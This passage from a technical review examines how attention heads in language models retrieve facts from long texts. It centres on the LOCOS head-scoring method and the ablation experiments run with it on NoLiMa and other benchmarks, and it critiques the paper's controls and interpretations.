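Many questions have several relevant passages, so recall with one passage selected can't come close to 100. The reasoning made no difference to recall with one passage selected and improved it only when more were selected. This fits the idea that the question leads to one piece of evidence and the reasoning to others. However, each row uses the two best heads for its own type of attention, and only one head is in both pairs. The model had also read the passages before it wrote its reasoning, so the reasoning could repeat their words. That would restore a literal match, as writing before answering can do on NoLiMa.

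In this test, reranking the candidates with the question's own tokens and just two attention heads raised recall in the top three to 69.2, from 62.1 for the 8-billion-parameter embedding model that had supplied them. As with Stella, this suggests more than BM25-style matching, though shared words may still have helped.

Zhang and colleagues' QRHeads do not seem to have been tested on NoLiMa in any published work. The closest evidence that such heads can work there comes from QGPM, which selected a few heads that often attended from the question to the right needle. But QGPM selected those heads using NoLiMa samples, and selecting on chat histories may yield different heads.

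Masking QRHeads on NoLiMa would test them more directly. In a similar experiment, Gema and colleagues disabled heads chosen only by their attention to NoLiMa's needles, but measured that attention while the model wrote its answer, not while it read the question.

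## Heads scored by what they write: the LOCOS experiments

The copy-paste score and QRscore use attention to measure where a head reads, but they don't measure what it writes. Gema and colleagues ranked heads by their output instead, with a method called Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS). They disabled LOCOS heads and copy-paste heads on NoLiMa, so their experiments directly test whether copy-paste heads retrieve the needle when it shares no keyword with the question.

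### Building the score

Suppose the model is about to write "Yuki". A head attends to the token at position $j$ with weight $\alpha_j$, and its OV circuit turns the value vector there, $v_j$, into an output:

$$o_j = \alpha_j W_O v_j$$

The dot product of this output and the unembedding vector for "Yuki", $u$, estimates how much the head raises the score of "Yuki" by reading that position:

$$\phi_j = u \cdot o_j = \alpha_j \,(u \cdot W_O v_j)$$

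This is the amount of attention multiplied by how strongly the head's output favours the answer.

Gema and colleagues illustrate the difference with two heads that both read "Eiffel Tower" in a needle about Yuki. Head A gives the phrase 0.30 of its attention but writes nothing that favours "Yuki", so it contributes about 0. Head B gives the phrase only 0.08 of its attention but contributes 1.3. At the same rate per unit of attention, it would contribute nearly 5 if it attended as much as head A. LOCOS therefore ranks head B first, whereas ranking by attention would put head A first.

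The next step compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle has $n$ of the context's $N$ tokens, the contrast is

$$\sum_{j \in \text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} \phi_j$$

The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. The subtraction removes most of the credit from a head that raises "Yuki" whatever it reads. In an invented example, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token context contributes 4.7, and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 between them. The contrast is

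$$4.7 - \frac{12}{2988} \times 58.3 \approx 4.5$$

A head's final score is its average contrast over all the steps at which the model writes a correct answer token, counting only trials that the model answers correctly.

The score doesn't measure what later layers do with a head's output or whether the head selected the right person. If "Yuki" occurs only in the needle, a head that attends equally to every name in the text and copies them all still gets a positive score, because copying the other names adds little to the score of "Yuki".

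Gema and colleagues go too far in writing that no earlier detector of retrieval heads takes account of what a head writes. Ren and colleagues' semantic induction heads had to both attend to one item and favour a related one in their output. Kahardipraja, Achtibat and colleagues (2025), in *The Atlas of In-Context Learning*, also found retrieval heads by attribution, which traces an answer back to the parts of the model that contributed to it. The ablations on NoLiMa do seem to be new.

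### Disabling heads on NoLiMa

Gema and colleagues selected the heads with one-hop NoLiMa questions in contexts of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, then disabled them on 800 other trials. They compared LOCOS heads with random heads and with two sets of copy-paste heads, one found with ordinary needle tests and one found with NoLiMa itself. The results for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads, are ROUGE-L scores:

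| Heads disabled | 5 heads | 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copy-paste, found on ordinary needle tests | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copy-paste, found on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

The intact Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 on ROUGE-L, and with random heads disabled it scored between 0.358 and 0.402. ROUGE-L here is the number of words the reply shares with the correct answer, divided by the length of that answer. Since the answer is a single name, each trial should score either 0 or 1. The intact model therefore gave the right name about 40% of the time, and with the 50 LOCOS heads disabled it never did in 800 trials.

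The pattern was similar in the other five models (Qwen3-14B and 32B, Gemma-3-12B and 27B, and OLMo-3.1-32B). Disabling 50 LOCOS heads brought the score close to zero in all of them except Qwen3-32B, where it fell to 0.077. Qwen3-32B has 4,096 heads, so 50 is about 1% of them, compared with 4% in Qwen3-8B.

The paper describes the ablation inconsistently. In one appendix, the researchers replace each head's query at every token with that head's average query. In another, they describe software that sets the queries to zero at each generation step. A zero query makes a head attend equally to all tokens, while an average query can preserve patterns such as attending to the first token. The two methods could therefore impair the model to different degrees.

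Qwen3-8B lost 27% of its NoLiMa score without its 50 copy-paste heads. So these heads matter somewhat, but the model can usually find and name the character without them. Bayram masked the retrieval heads of Qwen2.5-7B on a fully literal test, and accuracy fell from 100% to 58%. Losses of 42% and 27% aren't very far apart, especially since the models and the definitions of a retrieval head differ.

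A fair comparison of how much copy-paste heads matter on NoLiMa and on literal tests would disable the same heads on both, in one model. Gema and colleagues did this with LOCOS heads, but they didn't disable the copy-paste heads on the literal test, so their results don't establish that copy-paste heads matter less on NoLiMa.

The copy-paste heads found on NoLiMa did even less. The highest copy-paste score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needle tests to 0.03 on NoLiMa. Gema and colleagues say this is because the question is non-literal, so the token a head attends to rarely matches the answer. But the answer is a name that appears in the needle, so a head could attend to it and get credit.

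The formula offers a simpler explanation. Wu and colleagues divide the number of copied tokens by the length of the needle. An ordinary needle test asks for most of the needle, while NoLiMa asks for one name. If a needle has 20 tokens and the name has one, a head that copies the name perfectly scores

$$\frac{1}{20} = 0.05$$

If Gema and colleagues kept this formula, a score of 0.03 could belong to a head that copied the name in more than half of the trials. But the division hardly changes the order of the heads, so it doesn't explain why disabling the top 50 had so little effect. Perhaps few heads gave the name more attention than they gave any other token, and most of the 50 had scores too close to zero to rank reliably.

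### The same score without the writing

LOCOS counts a head's attention to every needle token, whereas the copy-paste score counts only the token with the most attention and requires it to match the reply. LOCOS also subtracts the contribution of the rest of the text. To isolate the effect of the OV circuit from these other differences, Gema and colleagues built an attention-only control, which keeps the same contrast and averaging but replaces $\phi_j$ with $\alpha_j$.

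The table gives NoLiMa scores with heads from each method disabled, so lower numbers mean that the method found more important heads:

| Model | Heads disabled | LOCOS | Attention only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

LOCOS was also better on Gemma-3-12B, and the two methods did about equally well on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. So scoring heads by their output helps in three models, makes little difference in two, and gives worse results in one.

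In Qwen3-8B, about half of LOCOS's advantage over copy-paste heads comes from the change in how it counts attention. With 50 heads disabled, the model scores 0.292 if they are copy-paste heads, 0.148 if they are picked by the attention-only control, and 0.000 if they are picked by LOCOS. The attention-only control therefore finds many heads that matter, although Gema and colleagues argue that attention-based detectors miss non-literal heads by construction. This control resembles the CompressKV score, which adds up a head's attention to the whole answer span. Gema and colleagues discuss CompressKV in an appendix but did not test its heads.

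They tried to explain the reversal on Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that partly corrects for what later layers do to a head's output. The corrected LOCOS nearly caught up with the attention-only control when they disabled many heads. But when they disabled only a few, removing the heads it selected did less harm than removing those selected by the original version. Ignoring later layers therefore explains at most part of the reversal. Later layers also transform a head's output in non-linear ways, which a linear map can't capture.

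### Circularity and general damage

LOCOS selects heads because they raise the score of the right answer, so disabling them is almost bound to lower it, which could make the test circular. To check this, Gema and colleagues disabled the 50 heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they describe as pushing strongly toward the answer, but mainly from outside the needle. Disabling these heads did no more harm than disabling random ones, which they take as evidence against circularity.

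The formula makes that description doubtful. In the 3,000-token example, it divides the contribution from outside the needle by 249. A head that got nothing from the needle would have to raise "Yuki" by 249 units from the rest of the text to score −1, the same score as a head that lowers "Yuki" by one unit from the needle.

The most negative heads therefore probably suppress the answer. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) found such heads in a smaller model, OpenAI's early GPT-2 small, where they lower the scores of names in the text. Disabling suppressors shouldn't reduce accuracy, so this control doesn't address the objection. A better control would disable heads that raise the answer's total score as much as the LOCOS heads do, but by reading other parts of the text.

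The tests without a long context are more convincing. Gema and colleagues tested the model on which country a city belongs to, on 100 popular questions from the factual dataset PopQA, and on sums such as 47 + 23. Disabling the LOCOS heads left accuracy close to normal. If the model needed these heads to write any answer at all, it would have failed these tests too. The sums also required it to read two numbers from the prompt, so it could still use information a few tokens away.

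But all these prompts are very short, so they can't show whether the model still writes sensible replies after reading thousands of tokens. A score of exactly zero on NoLiMa could mean that Qwen3-8B named the wrong characters, said the text didn't contain the answer, or wrote nonsense. Gema and colleagues report scores but no sample replies, so readers can't tell which.

The LOCOS experiments combine the two kinds of test in a dissociation score, which is the proportion of NoLiMa performance lost minus the proportion lost on the short questions. LOCOS heads had the highest peak score in all six models, but this adds little to the ablation results. Disabling 50 copy-paste heads lowered Qwen3-8B's NoLiMa score by only 27%, so their dissociation score at that point could hardly exceed 0.27, even if performance on the short questions did not fall.

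The random-head control also has a weakness. It drew heads from the whole network, but in the Qwen3 models the ten highest-scoring groups of LOCOS heads are all in the last quarter of the layers. Disabling 50 heads in neighbouring layers might do more damage than disabling 50 scattered ones, regardless of what the heads do. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026), a study of models that process both text and images, uses a fairer control that draws random heads from the same layers as the heads being tested.

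Gema and colleagues also tested heads one at a time in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They ran the model without a usable needle, inserted one head's output from a normal run, and measured how much this favoured the right answer. The ten heads with the largest effect were again mostly in late layers, but only two of them in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B were also among the top ten LOCOS heads. They therefore treat the LOCOS heads as important as a group, but not necessarily individually.

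That is plausible, because one head can compensate for another. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found backup heads that contribute to the answer when the usual name-copying heads are disabled. Backup heads could also explain some of what Qwen3-8B retains without its copy-paste heads.

Some LOCOS heads are harder to interpret as retrieval heads. In Gemma-3-12B, several high-scoring heads are in the first layer, where a head's query depends only on the current token. When the model starts its answer, that query can't contain any information about Dresden or opera houses. These heads may copy names indiscriminately, or later layers may cancel their output.

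### Literal tests and chained evidence

Disabling the heads that LOCOS identified lowered scores on Kamradt's needle test in five of the six models, so in those models the heads don't work only when a literal match is missing. The NoLiMa score fell faster than the Kamradt score in every model, and the gap widened as Gema and colleagues disabled more heads. They conclude that some of the heads are used in both kinds of retrieval and others matter only for non-literal retrieval.

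The larger drop on NoLiMa has other possible causes. The researchers selected the heads on NoLiMa, which favours a larger effect there, and didn't check whether LOCOS heads selected on the literal test show the opposite pattern. The scoring is also stricter on NoLiMa, where a wrong name scores zero. On the sandwich question, a reply that mentions the sandwich but omits Dolores Park gets partial credit because it shares words with the correct answer.

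NoLiMa may also be more fragile. Qwen3-8B answers only 40% of its questions correctly before any ablation, and a little damage could make it fail many of those too. When Anand and colleagues disabled heads, some of the same tasks collapsed in different models, but the damage from disabling a given task's heads barely correlated between models, with an $R^2$ of 0.02 to 0.15. A large drop can therefore depend as much on the task as on the choice of heads.

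Gema and colleagues then tried two benchmarks they hadn't used to select heads. MuSiQue questions require facts from several paragraphs. In BABILong, a story about people and objects is hidden in a long text, and the model has to work out where an object is now. With 50 LOCOS heads disabled, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue and from 0.62 to 0.20 on BABILong.

Without its LOCOS heads, Qwen3-8B scores about as low on MuSiQue as a model would without the paragraphs. *Failure Modes in Multi-Hop QA* (2026) reports that several models of similar size scored near zero on MuSiQue without the documents. Qwen3-8B therefore seems to make little use of the paragraphs when those heads are removed.

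The experiments tested 12 combinations of six models and two benchmarks. Disabling LOCOS heads lowered accuracy more than disabling any other set of heads in six combinations, and lowered it by at least 0.10 in eight. Disabling random heads changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 in 11 of the 12. But on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, disabling copy-paste heads lowered accuracy more than disabling LOCOS heads in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B.

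On BABILong, disabling LOCOS heads lowered accuracy in every model, while disabling copy-paste heads slightly raised it in Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-27B and OLMo-3.1-32B. This contrast is interesting because BABILong's links are literal. For example, one story says that Daniel grabbed the football and then that he went to the kitchen, and the question is "Where is the football?" The word "football" leads to Daniel, "Daniel" leads to the kitchen, and the answer "kitchen" is in the text.

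The story mentions several places, so the model has to track the order of events as well as copy text. But it doesn't have to recognize a paraphrase or use world knowledge. LOCOS heads can therefore matter more than copy-paste heads on a task where every link shares a word. This counts against a simple division in which copy-paste heads handle literal retrieval and LOCOS heads handle the rest.

### The answer is in the needle

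Every NoLiMa needle contains the answer, contrary to how Gema and colleagues describe the benchmark. This affects how the LOCOS heads can be interpreted. In the worked example, a head attends to "Kiasma", the name of a museum in Helsinki, and writes "Yuki". Gema and colleagues call this the same kind of operation as reading "Paris" and writing "France". But a head's weights could store the link from Paris to France because it is general knowledge, whereas nothing about a museum in Helsinki implies that Yuki lives next to it.

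The head can write "Yuki" from that position only if earlier layers have already brought the name into the vector at "Kiasma". The name it passes on then comes from the text. The model still needs to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki, but it uses that knowledge to connect the needle with the question.

A LOCOS head might also attend to "Yuki" itself and copy it, so some of the supposedly non-literal heads could be ordinary copying heads that the stricter copy-paste rule missed.

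In GPT-2 small, what a copying head copies can depend on the output of earlier heads. Wang and colleagues studied sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then repeat John's name, so that the next word should be "Mary". *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains that heads in layers 7 and 8 produce a signal about which name to ignore. Name mover heads in layers 9 to 11, the last three layers, use that signal in their queries to attend to "Mary" and copy it.

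LOCOS heads may be the name movers of NoLiMa. Earlier parts of the model would match the question about Helsinki to the sentence about Kiasma, and the late heads would use that match to find the name and write it. The heads' position in the last layers of the Qwen3 models fits this account. The effect of the ablation also fits. The ablation changes a head's query but not its OV circuit, so the heads no longer attend to the right places and the score drops. This would happen whether the heads copy a name or transform a meaning.

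The same head can also do both. *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) used each head's weights to infer which relations it can apply to a word. All three name movers in GPT-2 small copy names, and each also applies many other relations. A head that copies words in one task might therefore convert them into related words in another, much as concept-level heads can pass on a word's meaning.

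The data to test this on NoLiMa must already exist, since LOCOS computes a contribution for each position before adding them up. Splitting the needle's total by token would show how much comes from "Yuki" and how much from "Kiasma" and the other words. Comparing the two word orders would also help, because when the name comes last, the vector at "Kiasma" can't contain it, so a head that reads the name from there should lose most of its score.

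Testing non-literal answers would require a question whose answer isn't in the text, such as which city Yuki lives in. A head that read "Kiasma" and wrote "Helsinki" would be converting one word into another, as Gema and colleagues describe.

The experiments also leave open why accuracy falls in long texts. Their longest NoLiMa contexts had 5,000 tokens, whereas Modarressi and colleagues found the largest losses at 32,000 and beyond. The same heads may well matter at those lengths. In *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?*, masking heads identified at 8,000 tokens cut text-retrieval accuracy to 9.1% at 100,000 to 131,000 tokens. But explaining the decline would require measuring how the LOCOS heads' attention and output change as the text grows. Gema and colleagues also used only one-hop questions, so they didn't test whether a second hop depends on other heads.

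They also did not compare LOCOS heads with QRHeads in the main experiments or the appendices. QRscore measures attention while the model reads the question, whereas LOCOS measures output while it writes the answer. If QRHeads find the needle and LOCOS heads output the name, disabling QRHeads only at the question's tokens should make the LOCOS heads attend to the wrong sentence. Disabling LOCOS heads only while the model writes should leave the QRHeads' attention to the needle unchanged.
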